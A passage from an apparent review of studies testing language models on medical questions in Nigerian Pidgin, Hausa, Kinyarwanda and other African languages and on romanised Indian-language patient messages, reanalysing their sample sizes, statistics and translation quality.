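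The size of the loss is much less certain. Llama lost a correct diagnosis in three of 20 Pidgin cases, a share with a Wilson interval of 5% to 36%. If the true share is 15% and no answers improve, a 20-case test would reach significance only about 7% of the time, because it would need at least six losses. About 50 cases would raise that chance to roughly 80%, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

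The experiment also cannot establish which of the two varieties lowers accuracy more. Gabriel and Yusuf describe a "systematic accuracy gradient" for Llama, from standard English down through Pidgin to Yoruba-inflected English, but Llama got only one more case right in Pidgin than in Yoruba-inflected English (13 against 12). N-ATLaS got four more right in Yoruba-inflected English than in Pidgin.

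The experiment also has no control for rewording, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Gabriel and Yusuf attribute Llama's changed diagnoses "solely" to the language, but a person who rewrites a case also changes its length, emphasis and order of details. Some answers would probably change if the same person rewrote the case in standard English. If a second standard English version changed four of N-ATLaS's answers, for example, Pidgin would account for only part of the ten changes. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) included such a comparison when they tested 12 open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 matched cases in different English styles. This let them estimate the average loss at between 8.2 and 11.0 points.

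The cases are also narrow, since each requires only a choice between three labels, and a written description may not contain enough information to distinguish COVID-19 from another pneumonia. Gabriel and Yusuf don't mention any independent clinician checking the correct answers. They also don't break down the language results by diagnosis, so readers can't tell how many errors were missed illnesses and how many were false alarms like the one above.

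Llama's 80% score in standard English is a poor guide to how it would do in a clinic. In *IyàwóBench*, Gabriel and colleagues gave it 200 fever cases to triage, all in English, and it got 39% right. Half of the cases needed referral within the hour, so a program that always chose that option would have scored 50%.

Health workers in Oyo State use neither model. Gabriel and Yusuf present their findings as directly relevant to Iyawo, the tool that Gabriel founded, but Iyawo runs on Claude Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model that they did not test in Pidgin. Their results apply more directly to centres that would need to run a model locally.

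### Did the Nigerian model really do worse?

Surprisingly, N-ATLaS, a model built for Nigeria, lost twice as many points in Pidgin as the general-purpose Llama, a result Gabriel and Yusuf call the "Localisation Paradox". The evidence for a paradox is thin. N-ATLaS got 11 Pidgin cases right and Llama got 13. That difference can't be statistically significant, because even the most lopsided split, in which Llama got every case N-ATLaS did plus two more, gives p = 0.5. N-ATLaS did better than Llama in both other varieties, and answered 43 of the 60 texts correctly overall, compared with Llama's 41.

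There is better evidence that N-ATLaS was less consistent than Llama. Its answer changed in ten cases, and Llama's in three. A McNemar test comparing the models on whether each answer changed gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how many cases changed for both. For a developer choosing between the two for Pidgin speakers, this difference in consistency matters more than the two-case gap in accuracy.

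The totals also fit a simpler failure, in which N-ATLaS answered "COVID-19" to every Pidgin case and so got 11 right. The other published figures, 17 right answers in standard English and the same answer to both versions in ten cases, would follow if in standard English it had recognised ten of the 11 COVID-19 patients, given nobody else that label, and got seven of the other nine cases right. Many other patterns could produce the same totals. But if this one occurred, the model had stopped distinguishing between patients in Pidgin, which is a different fault from misreading particular phrases. A list of the labels it chose would show whether this happened.

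### Was N-ATLaS trained on Pidgin?

Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that N-ATLaS performed poorly on the everyday Naija that patients use because it was trained mainly on formal writing, including the BBC's variety of Pidgin. They cite the gap between the two varieties in the WARRI translation test, but WARRI did not include N-ATLaS, which came out later.

Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM* may do badly in Pidgin simply because Pidgin was apparently never one of its languages. The developer's model card lists about 318,000 training examples in English, about 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and none in Pidgin. Pidgin isn't on the card's list of supported languages either, and Afolabi and colleagues, who tested the model later, list the same four languages.

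N-ATLaS may still have been trained on some Pidgin. Awarri Technologies names the BBC's Pidgin service and the newspaper *Punch* as web sources for synthetic (program-generated) training examples. The card doesn't specify the language of those examples, and they could be English texts based on Pidgin articles. So Gabriel and Yusuf could be right that any Pidgin in the training data came from the BBC, but there is no sign that it was a major part of the training.

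They also describe N-ATLaS as trained on 11,000 hours of speech from 21 African languages. Awarri Technologies instead describes it as a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters that the company trained further on about 392 million tokens (words or parts of words) of written instructions and answers. The N-ATLaS release also includes four speech-recognition models, which may explain the mention of speech data. The difference matters because readers might expect a model trained on thousands of hours of conversation to cope with everyday speech, but the text model had no such training.

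The adaptation seems to have worked in the languages it targeted. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) compared the model with Meta's instruction-trained Llama 3 8B on seven types of language task, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Average scores rose from 24.4 to 38.4 in Yoruba, from 27.7 to 38.7 in Igbo, from 28.9 to 44.1 in Hausa and from 54.8 to 62.8 in English. The comparison didn't include Pidgin, so it can't show whether the extra training helped there. It could have made the model worse, because further training on some languages can weaken a model in others. On questions about Nigerian statistics, however, Afolabi and colleagues found only a modest difference, with N-ATLaS answering 15% correctly in English and 11% in Pidgin.

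The format of the instruction may also have affected the results. In the same comparison with Llama 3, N-ATLaS averaged 62.8 in English when its input followed the chat format and 36.6 when it didn't. Gabriel and Yusuf used one instruction throughout and do not give its exact wording or format. A wrong format probably isn't the main cause, since N-ATLaS got 85% in standard English under the same conditions. But a model this sensitive to format should be tested with several instructions before anyone draws conclusions from ten changed answers.

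A fairly small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Native speakers would write each case twice, in the BBC's style and in everyday Naija, and researchers would give both versions to N-ATLaS and to the Llama model it was built from. If Gabriel and Yusuf are right, N-ATLaS should handle the BBC style and fail on Naija. If its extra training damaged its Pidgin, it should do worse than the original Llama on both. If the training made no difference to its Pidgin, the two models should do about equally well.

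### General knowledge questions in West African Pidgin English

*That Ain't Right* (Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a larger but non-medical test, also found lower accuracy in pidgin. It put 100 factual questions to three models in standard English, West African Pidgin English and African American English. The questions, on subjects such as history, sport and religion, came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test that normally supplies a passage containing each answer. The models had to answer from memory, without the passages, in fewer than 20 words. Three people marked the 900 answers as right or wrong, and on a shared subset they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.89).

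The table gives the share of answers that were wrong, with the published p-value for each comparison with standard English.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | West African Pidgin English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.48 (p = 0.331) | 0.53 (p = 0.075) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.57 (p = 0.332) | 0.64 (p = 0.032) |
| Grok 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 (p = 0.645) | 0.69 (p = 0.007) |

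Accuracy was 8 to 13 points lower in pidgin, and two of the three drops were statistically significant at the 5% level. For African American English, the differences were small, with accuracy sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

The p-values overstate the strength of the pidgin result. They match those from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in errors, and they treat the standard English error rate as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. A two-sided test would roughly double them, to about 0.15 for Gemini, 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.01 for Grok. If the test also allowed for uncertainty in the standard English rate, but ignored the matching between questions, the p-values would be about 0.26, 0.15 and 0.06, in the same order.

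McNemar's test would have suited these matched questions better, but Coggins and colleagues do not report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. GPT-4o-mini got ten fewer questions right in pidgin, which would be significant under the exact version of the test only if no more than 20 of the 100 answers changed between right and wrong. The limit would be 12 for Gemini and about 37 for Grok, so Grok's drop is the most likely to be significant.

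The pidgin itself may also differ from what speakers write. Coggins and colleagues produced it with PidginUNMT, a translation program, and then had a speaker review the results. Their published example includes "wetin na one other factor dat na pushin' di amazon rainforest". The program seems to have put *na* wherever the English had "is". For "that is pushing", a speaker would be more likely to write something like *wey dey push*. The native speakers who wrote Afolabi and colleagues' questions used *wetin be* and *wey* where this example has *wetin na* and *dat*.

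As with rule-based conversion, text like this could exaggerate the loss through its unnatural grammar or understate it by staying close to English.

In a question about NASA, a model mistook *Chai*, a West African exclamation, for the name of a scientist. Factual questions don't normally include exclamations, so the translation program may have added it, in which case the two versions of the question didn't match. But a worried parent may well begin a medical question with an exclamation, and a model could mistake it for a name or a symptom.

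Coggins and colleagues also noticed that when the models misinterpreted a message, they usually answered without warning the user. In a clinic this could be worse than an obvious failure, because a health worker who can see the mistake can rephrase the complaint.

Other evidence on African American English is less reassuring. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found lower average accuracy on multiple-choice questions in several non-standard varieties of English. Among questions that models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in African American and Singaporean English was 5 to 16 points lower on one test and 7 to 20 points lower on another. Those larger figures overstate the net loss because they count right answers that turned wrong but not wrong answers that turned right. On this measure, the hypothetical model B from the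 previous section would drop 31 points, because it lost 25 of its 80 right answers, although its overall accuracy fell by only 10 points. But average accuracy was also lower over the full set of questions, so the small differences in Coggins and colleagues' test don't prove that African American English causes no difficulty.

The general knowledge test's main advantage over the 20 clinical cases is its larger size, though it also used more capable models than Llama 3.1 8B. All three of its models dated from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Their accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points, slightly less than Llama's 15-point drop on the clinical cases, but the difference isn't meaningful because Llama's drop came from only three cases.

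### Other tests in Pidgin

No larger comparison of medical answers in standard English and Pidgin seems to have followed. In July 2026, Gabriel and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions again, but in Hausa and without N-ATLaS. *Wazobia Eval*, a Pidgin benchmark published in August 2026, covers emotion, sarcasm and cultural reasoning but has no medical questions. Sarcasm and indirect speech could still affect how a patient describes an illness.

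The closest thing to a second clinical test is a study of depression screening, *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded young Nigerian adults talking in Pidgin about sleep, eating and other topics from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. A team of psychologists, linguists and native speakers transcribed the 432 recordings and rated the severity of the symptom in each answer from 0 to 3. The researchers then trained three models on most of the answers and tested them on 42 others.

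These were real people's words, an advantage over cases that researchers write themselves. The team interpreted one speaker's *my head just dey heavy* as low energy or mental fatigue, although it looks like a description of a headache. GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had a reported accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 82.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 71.8% for Phi-3-mini.

The result suggests that a capable model can learn to interpret Pidgin descriptions of distress from a few hundred examples. It can't show how much accuracy models lose on Pidgin, because the team did not test the same answers in standard English. All three models had also been specially trained on Pidgin, unlike the models in Gabriel and Yusuf's experiment.

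The reported percentages are hard to reconcile with a test of 42 answers. A model could score 92.9% (39 right) or 95.2% (40 right), but not 94.5%, and the other two accuracies don't correspond to a whole number of answers either. Olufadewa and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different number of answers, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Even if GPT-4.1 got 40 of the 42 right, the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 99%.

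## How do medical answers hold up in African languages, and do stronger models close the gap?

Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its words from English, which helps models understand it. Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu share far less vocabulary with English, and small models that answer medical questions well in English often fail in these languages. The strongest models do much better. On one set of medical exam questions, three of them scored as well in Swahili as in English, but somewhat worse in Yoruba and Zulu. Two of the three did far worse in Wolof, a language of Senegal and the Gambia.

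### Examination questions in twelve languages

The broadest evidence comes from *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, GlobMed-Bench, tests 56 models on 9,670 questions in 12 languages, including Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof. Twelve of the models are proprietary and 44 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The questions come from six existing medical tests, four of which consist of multiple-choice exam questions. In the other two, the model decides whether one medical statement implies or contradicts another. The team translated the questions and instructions, and ran every test five times.

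The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ten of the models on MedExpQA, one of the examination tests. The test has 125 questions, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 88 | 82 | 83 | 78 |
| o4-mini | 88 | 88 | 82 | 78 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 87 | 87 | 82 | 73 | 57 |
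| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 80 | 70 | 69 | 57 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88 | 79 | 74 | 74 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76 | 69 | 68 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79 | 49 | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| MedGemma 4B | 67 | 42 | 30 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 28 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 | 30 | 15 | 19 | 14 |

The first four models are proprietary and the rest are open-weight. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the Pidgin experiment, got 70% right in English but only 13% in Yoruba and 9% in Zulu. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so the model must often have failed to choose an option. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only four points lower in Yoruba than in English, a difference of five questions out of 125, which is too small to rule out chance.

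Size alone doesn't explain these differences. Qwen2.5 72B has more than three times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20B and did slightly better in English, but it got 28% right in Yoruba while the smaller model got 62%. An English score also can't predict how a model will do in Wolof. The top five models are within about a point of each other in English but 36 points apart in Wolof.

The strongest models hold up less well on MedNLI, in which they judge how two statements based on clinical notes relate. For instance, the statement that a patient has chest pain contradicts a note that the patient "denies chest pain". Average scores over three runs fell from 84% in English to 59% in Yoruba for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 86% to 54% for GPT-5, and from 89% to 52% for o4-mini. All three models lost about 21 points in Zulu.

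The format of the tests may explain much of the contrast. An examination question usually contains several clues, so a model can miss a phrase and still choose the right answer. The relationship between two short statements can depend on a single word, such as "denies". Examination questions are also widely available online, and a model trained on one might recognise it in translation. The meaning of a patient's message can also depend on a single phrase, such as *e no fit drink*, so the MedNLI results are a reason not to rely on the examination scores alone.

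Translation may also account for some of the loss. Yang and colleagues translated the questions with Anthropic's Claude models and a medical dictionary that covered eight of the 12 languages but none of the four African ones. Medical experts rated samples in Swahili and Yoruba, but not in Wolof or Zulu. The instructions could also have caused errors. In BioNLI, the other test that uses pairs of statements, the Yoruba instruction uses *ìbéèrè* for the second statement. The multiple-choice instruction uses the same word for "question", so a model might reasonably try to answer the statement.

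BioNLI offers only two labels, yet GPT-4o got just 45% right in English. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 50% in English and 71% in Yoruba, and Llama 3.3 70B got 58% in English and 69% in Wolof. These models almost certainly don't understand Yoruba or Wolof better than English. They may favour one label, more strongly in some languages than in others, which would raise the score wherever that label was correct more often. Yang and colleagues average BioNLI with the other five tests in their overall scores, so those scores are a poor measure of how much a model's performance drops in a particular language.

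They also report p-values for the differences between languages, the lowest below 0.0001. But these come from comparing five runs on the same questions, so they show whether a difference would recur if the same model answered those questions again, not whether it would hold for new questions. MedExpQA has only 125 questions, and running the test five times doesn't add more.

Yang and colleagues also ran a small test with free-text answers, using 30 conversations from HealthBench to test Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. They report that differences between languages persisted. However, a model marked the English answers, while two medical experts marked those in each of the other languages, so some of the difference from English could be due to the change of markers.

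### Did poor translation cause the losses?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) partially checked these translations in *HealMed*. They took 1,000 medical questions in English, used the GlobMed translations for seven other languages, including Swahili and Zulu, and made a new translation for Thai. Two bilingual medical experts then reviewed every translated question and corrected it where necessary.

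The experts rated the accuracy of the original translations at 4.50 out of 5 in Swahili and 4.60 in Zulu, and changed fewer than 2% of the words. Across 14 models, accuracy on the corrected multiple-choice and paired-statement questions was still lower than in English, by an average of 15.4 percentage points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu, so bad translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The best models also scored well, which they could not have done if translation had made the questions unintelligible. No similar review covers every Yoruba or Wolof question, but Gemini's 83% on the Yoruba examination questions suggests that most of those were clear enough to answer.

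*HealMed* also compared scores on the original and corrected test translations. Scores moved up or down by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 points in Zulu, and the paper concludes that translation quality materially affects the results. The Zulu figure is surprisingly large for a revision that changed about one word in a hundred, and some of it is probably noise. Each of the six tests contributed only about 100 questions, so one changed answer moves a score by about a point. The averages also ignore the direction of each change, so random gains and losses add up instead of cancelling out.

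Four of the 14 models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) were released more recently than any in GlobMed-Bench. These four and o4-mini were the only proprietary models, and their accuracy fell least. On average, they scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. Including Thai probably makes the drop in the African languages look smaller than it was, because models in general did about as well in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese. If the proprietary models lost nothing in Thai, their average drop in Swahili and Zulu would be between about 3 and 8 points.

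The nine open-weight models did much worse. None averaged above 60% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while the proprietary models averaged 79% to 84%. Nine of the 14 models, almost certainly the open-weight ones, lost at least 20 points in Zulu. Losses also varied widely among the open-weight models. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B both had about 65% overall accuracy, but Gemma lost 9.7 points in the three lower-resource languages and Qwen lost 26.8.

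The team also asked ten of the models for free-text answers, which another model marked from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the less-resourced ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. The eight open-weight models all scored lower in the less-resourced languages. Across the ten models, the share of answers scoring below 3 rose from 10% in English to 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. In Zulu, 64% of answers had problems with medical terms, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages.

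These free-text results are less reliable than the multiple-choice ones, because the team compared the marking model with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, not in Swahili or Zulu. Agreement was good in Thai but poor in Japanese, where the model marked answers 0.76 points lower than the experts. Any bias against good answers in Swahili or Zulu, however, would have to have left the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash unaffected.

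### Twelve questions in Hausa

Neither benchmark includes Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria. Gabriel and colleagues tested Hausa in July 2026, using questions that required answers in sentences. Gabriel is also the first author of the Pidgin study, so the two experiments don't come from independent teams.

For each of its three diseases (malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis), the test had four questions:

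- **Treatment:** how to treat the disease.
- **Emergency:** what to do about a patient with a danger sign. The malaria case was a child who could not drink.
- **Leading question:** whether it would be all right to do something harmful. A tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which should last six months. Stopping early can lead to drug-resistant disease.
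- **Traditional remedy:** whether a local preparation would be enough.

Five of the six models had 4 to 9 billion parameters and ran locally. Two of these, MedGemma 4B and BioMistral, had extra training on medical material, while Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were general-purpose models. The team ran all five in quantised form, which saves memory by storing the numbers inside a model less precisely. The sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, which the team used through Google's Gemini service. The paper doesn't name the version.

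Raters gave each answer 2 if it was correct, 1 if it was partial, 0 if it was wrong, missing or unintelligible, and −1 if it was harmful. The five local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, and all of them did worse in Hausa. Gemma 2 9B did best of the five in Hausa, falling from 1.83 to 0.67, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 1.83 to −0.33. The two medical models did no better in Hausa than the general-purpose ones. The frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

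The local models failed in different ways. MedGemma 4B ran out of time on most of the Hausa questions and returned nothing. Each timeout counts as 0, the same as a wrong answer, though the model might have done better with a longer time limit or a faster computer. Gemma 2 9B often refused to answer. BioMistral wrote text that the raters could not identify as any language. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language.

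An answer in Swahili is easy to recognise as a failure. To measure less obvious failures, the team defined a "Dangerous Confidence Rate", the share of answers that are confident, lack suitable caution and are clinically wrong. The paper doesn't report this rate, only how often answers were harmful.

### How many Hausa answers were harmful?

The published harm rate for the local models is 5% in English (3 of 60 answers) and 38% in Hausa (23 of 60). The Hausa figure depends heavily on who was judging. The two raters, whose kappa for harm was only 0.22, disagreed on 22 of the 128 answers, and in nearly every case only the first rater had called the answer harmful. If the published rates use the first rater's marks, the second rater must have called only about four of the 128 answers harmful. Even if all four were the local models' answers in Hausa, their harm rate there would be 7% by that rater's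 marks, instead of 38%.

Gabriel and colleagues trace the disagreement to garbled or evasive answers to emergency questions. The first rater considered such answers harmful because the patient would not learn that they needed urgent care, while the second looked only for dangerous advice. This can explain at most 18 of the 22 disagreements over Hausa answers, because there were only six models and three emergency questions.

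The team then settled the 22 cases with a rule that gibberish is harmful only if it fails to advise urgent action in an emergency, as any other answer would be. That brought the rate down to 25%, or 15 answers. The rule is sensible, but the team wrote it after seeing the disagreements, and nobody tested whether two new raters would apply it the same way. Harmful answers seem to have been more common in Hausa, but the study can't establish by how much.

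The evidence that correctness falls is much firmer. The raters agreed on it much more closely, and the second rater also scored the local models near zero in Hausa (0.18). But neither rater had clinical training. The paper's reference list also still has placeholders for the edition and year of the Nigerian guidelines, so readers can't check which versions the team used.

### The frontier model's eight answers

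Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies with small models and not with Hausa, since a frontier model could answer the same questions. But the frontier model probably didn't answer most of them. The study has 128 answers in total, and five local models answering twelve questions in two languages would account for 120, which leaves eight for the frontier model. The researchers mention that service errors reduced the number of frontier answers, but don't say how many remained.

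The published averages can also be used to work out which questions those eight answers were for. Scores are whole numbers, so an average of 1.75 from so few answers requires four in Hausa, three correct and one partial, and the other four must be in English. For each disease, the five local models gave 20 answers per language, and any frontier answers would add to these. The table shows the published averages for all six models together, with the total scores and numbers of answers that produce them.

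| Disease | Average in English | Total score / answers | Average in Hausa | Total score / answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1.25 | 25 / 20 | 0.15 | 3 / 20 |
| Sickle cell disease | 1.85 | 37 / 20 | −0.30 | −6 / 20 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.67 | 40 / 24 | 0.33 | 8 / 24 |

No whole-number total divided by 20 gives 1.67 or 0.33, so tuberculosis must have had more than 20 answers. Four extra answers in each language would produce these averages. The overall totals also agree, since the totals for the three diseases in English add up to 102, which is 94 for the local models (an average of 1.57) plus 8 for the frontier model. In Hausa they add up to 5, which is −2 for the local models plus 7 for the frontier model.

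All eight frontier answers therefore appear to concern tuberculosis. This is inferred from rounded averages, and the team's released score sheets would confirm or refute it. If so, the frontier model had no scored answers about malaria or sickle cell disease in either language, which means it was not scored on the disease where the local models did worst in Hausa.

The reconstruction allows a fairer comparison, because subtracting the frontier model's scores from the tuberculosis totals gives the local models' scores on the same four questions.

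| Models and questions | Answers per language | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local models, all questions | 60 | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Local models, tuberculosis only | 20 | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Frontier model, tuberculosis only | 4 | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The frontier model still has an advantage that easier questions don't explain, and the second rater gave all four of its Hausa answers full marks. But four answers from one model can't establish that frontier models are safe in Hausa. A model that answered one in four Hausa questions badly would still have about a 32% chance of giving no bad answers in a set of four.

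The poor answers in Hausa reflect both the language and the limits of small models. The local models did reasonably well on the same questions in English, so the language clearly mattered for them, but the stronger model apparently handled both languages. Testing the frontier model and two or three of its competitors on the other eight Hausa questions would take little effort and make this conclusion much firmer.

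### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

Much more data is available for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. The workers recorded themselves in Kinyarwanda, describing the sort of patients they see and what they wanted to ask a clinician. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings as incomplete, inaudible or otherwise unsuitable. Linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest and checked their English translations.

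Five models answered the questions: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron 70B, an open medical model. Fourteen Rwandan general practitioners and six senior nurses also answered them, as if advising a health worker who had contacted them. Senior doctors then scored a random selection of answers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and knowledge of local conditions. After removing cases on which the doctors couldn't agree, the team had results for 401 questions in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

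In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53, while Meditron 70B came last with 3.99. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models averaged 0.15 points lower than in English but still did better than the clinicians. Across both languages, Gemini 2 Flash beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points per criterion. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent in either language, compared with US$5.43 for a general practitioner's, though the team thinks it paid the clinicians more than such advice normally costs.

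This is good evidence that strong models can give useful advice in an African language. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But the drop of 0.15 is less precise than it looks, because the doctors scored different questions in English and Kinyarwanda. The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek R1. It appears to be one of the four models in the Kinyarwanda results, but the methods section describes it as unable to work in the language and leaves it out of the cost comparison.

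A small average drop could also hide serious failures. If 95 answers in 100 were just as good in Kinyarwanda and five fell from 4 to 1, the average would fall by 0.15. Some of the 11 criteria, such as the absence of demographic bias, may hardly depend on language, and including them would make the average drop smaller than the loss of accuracy. The number of answers in each language that scored 1 or 2 for possible harm would be a more useful measure of safety.

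The comparison with clinicians needs similar care. The clinicians' answers were shorter than the models', and scored well for leaving out irrelevant material but badly for omitting important information. Rutunda and colleagues suggest that the doctors preferred the models' longer, more structured answers. The doctors may also have recognised the models' answers by their style. A clinician advising a health worker can normally ask about anything unclear, but this experiment didn't allow that.

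The questions were also easier to understand than many real ones would be. The health workers had a day's training in describing a case fully, the nurses discarded about a fifth of the recordings, and the linguists corrected the transcripts before they were given to the models. A tool that worked directly from speech would have to handle its own transcription errors and descriptions that left out the patient's age or main symptom.

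### Which models could a clinic use?

Stronger models narrow the gap between English and African languages in every comparison here that includes them, and sometimes close it. How much they narrow it depends on the model, language and task. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on exam questions in English and Swahili, but a clinic serving Wolof speakers would have strong reason to prefer Gemini. Developers can find such differences only by testing models in the languages patients use, because a high English score or a "multilingual" label doesn't show them.

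The evidence on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters is discouraging for health centres without reliable internet. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and MedGemma 4B all did badly in both GlobMed-Bench and the Hausa study, although the two used different languages, questions and scoring methods. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer small models may be better. But these results don't justify giving any of the tested models to patients who write in Hausa or Yoruba.

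Some open-weight models may be good enough to run locally. Those tested in *HealMed* did much worse than the proprietary models, but they didn't include either of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. On the examination questions in GlobMed-Bench, gpt-oss-120B did better than Claude Sonnet 4 in both Yoruba and Zulu, and gpt-oss-20B came within about seven points of Claude in Yoruba and two in Zulu. Both need better hardware than a cheap laptop, but a hospital or health ministry could run one on its own server for clinics that have a local network. It would first need to test the model's free-text advice, because answering multiple-choice questions in Yoruba doesn't require a model to write Yoruba that a patient can follow.

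The newest models may have narrowed the gap further. The four recent proprietary models in *HealMed* lost little in Swahili and Zulu, but the team didn't test them in any West African language. Afolabi and colleagues tested newer models in Nigerian languages, but the drop they found in Yoruba was on questions about statistics. A model that knows fewer facts about a country in Yoruba doesn't necessarily give worse medical advice in Yoruba. None of these studies tested how a model released in 2026 advises a patient in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo.

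## What happens with messages that patients really send?

Almost all the results so far come from text that researchers wrote, translated or cleaned up. Patients' own messages are often shorter and vaguer, with unpredictable spelling and sometimes two languages in one sentence. In *Script Gap*, Khullar and colleagues tested models on real messages to a maternal-health service in India and found that accuracy fell when women typed Indian languages in Latin letters. The strongest models lost 1 to 8 points of weighted F1 overall. In most of the extra errors, the models labelled routine questions as too vague to judge, while the share of emergencies they caught hardly changed. Services in Kenya and South Africa have published a good deal about what patients write, but apparently no comparison of a model's accuracy between languages.

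### What patients type

Ngao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya*, studied text messages between nurses and women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The women's 65,572 messages averaged 36.5 characters, and 30% had fewer than ten. The invented message about the feverish four-year-old has about 110. One woman wrote only "yeah" after a nurse asked whether she still had a headache. Her message was labelled urgent, presumably because a lasting headache in pregnancy can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure. A researcher writing a test case would normally mention the headache and the pregnancy in the message itself.

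Many women also mix languages. *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages* (Obrocka, Gqaza and colleagues, 2019) examined 182,000 questions sent to MomConnect, South Africa's national service for pregnant women. In a random sample of 400, 11% combined two or more languages, as in *why ningaphenduli if umuntu ebuza something* ("why don't you reply if someone asks something").

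The language a woman registers in is a poor predictor of the language she will write in. About 56% of MomConnect's users had registered in English, but 76.5% of the sampled questions were entirely in English. isiZulu accounted for 20% of registrations but only 4.5% of questions. The women who asked questions may not have been typical of those who registered, but a service that chose its model by registered language would probably often choose the wrong one.

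Automatic language detection doesn't solve this. The program that Obrocka and colleagues tried labelled 77.5% of the sample correctly, barely more than the 76.5% they would have got by labelling every message English. *What is the best method of family planning for me?*, a 2019 study of a Kenyan family-planning service, used a different detector on 87,180 incoming messages. It classified 47% as English and 25% as Swahili, and could identify neither language in the remaining 28%.

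Local vocabulary adds another difficulty. In *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), local staff helped design simulated patients who write as real users do. Some of the Indian patients misspell Dolo, a local brand of paracetamol, or know their tablets only by colour and shape. Others complain of *jee-ghabrana*, which the paper translates literally as nausea but which people also use for feeling generally unwell.

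### Indian languages in Latin letters

Hindi has its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters and spell it as they like. One message in *Script Gap* reads *Tika kb lgega isko* ("When will this one get the vaccine"), with a vowel missing from both *kab* and *lagega*. *Script Gap* reports that 83% of its Hindi messages were romanised. Across all six languages other than English, the paper's appendix lists 1,774 romanised messages and 1,058 in native script, which makes the romanised share 63%. That leaves 321 of the 3,153 messages in English.

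People labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or lacking enough information to tell. They agreed fairly well (kappa 0.74), but agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, and there is no accepted standard to check them against. *KinyaMed* (2026), a project on triage in Kinyarwanda, looked for an instrument validated for judging urgency from a patient's own written words, without an examination or follow-up questions, and found none in any language. The World Health Organization's triage manual for sick children relies on staff being able to look at the child.

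Eight models then labelled the messages. The table shows how many points of weighted F1 the best five lost when messages were written in Latin letters instead of the language's own script.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Punjabi | 4.1 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Nepali | 9.5 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
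| Telugu | 11.4 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Marathi | 17.2 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 26.0 | 16.4 |
| Kannada | 18.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 26.4 | 23.8 |

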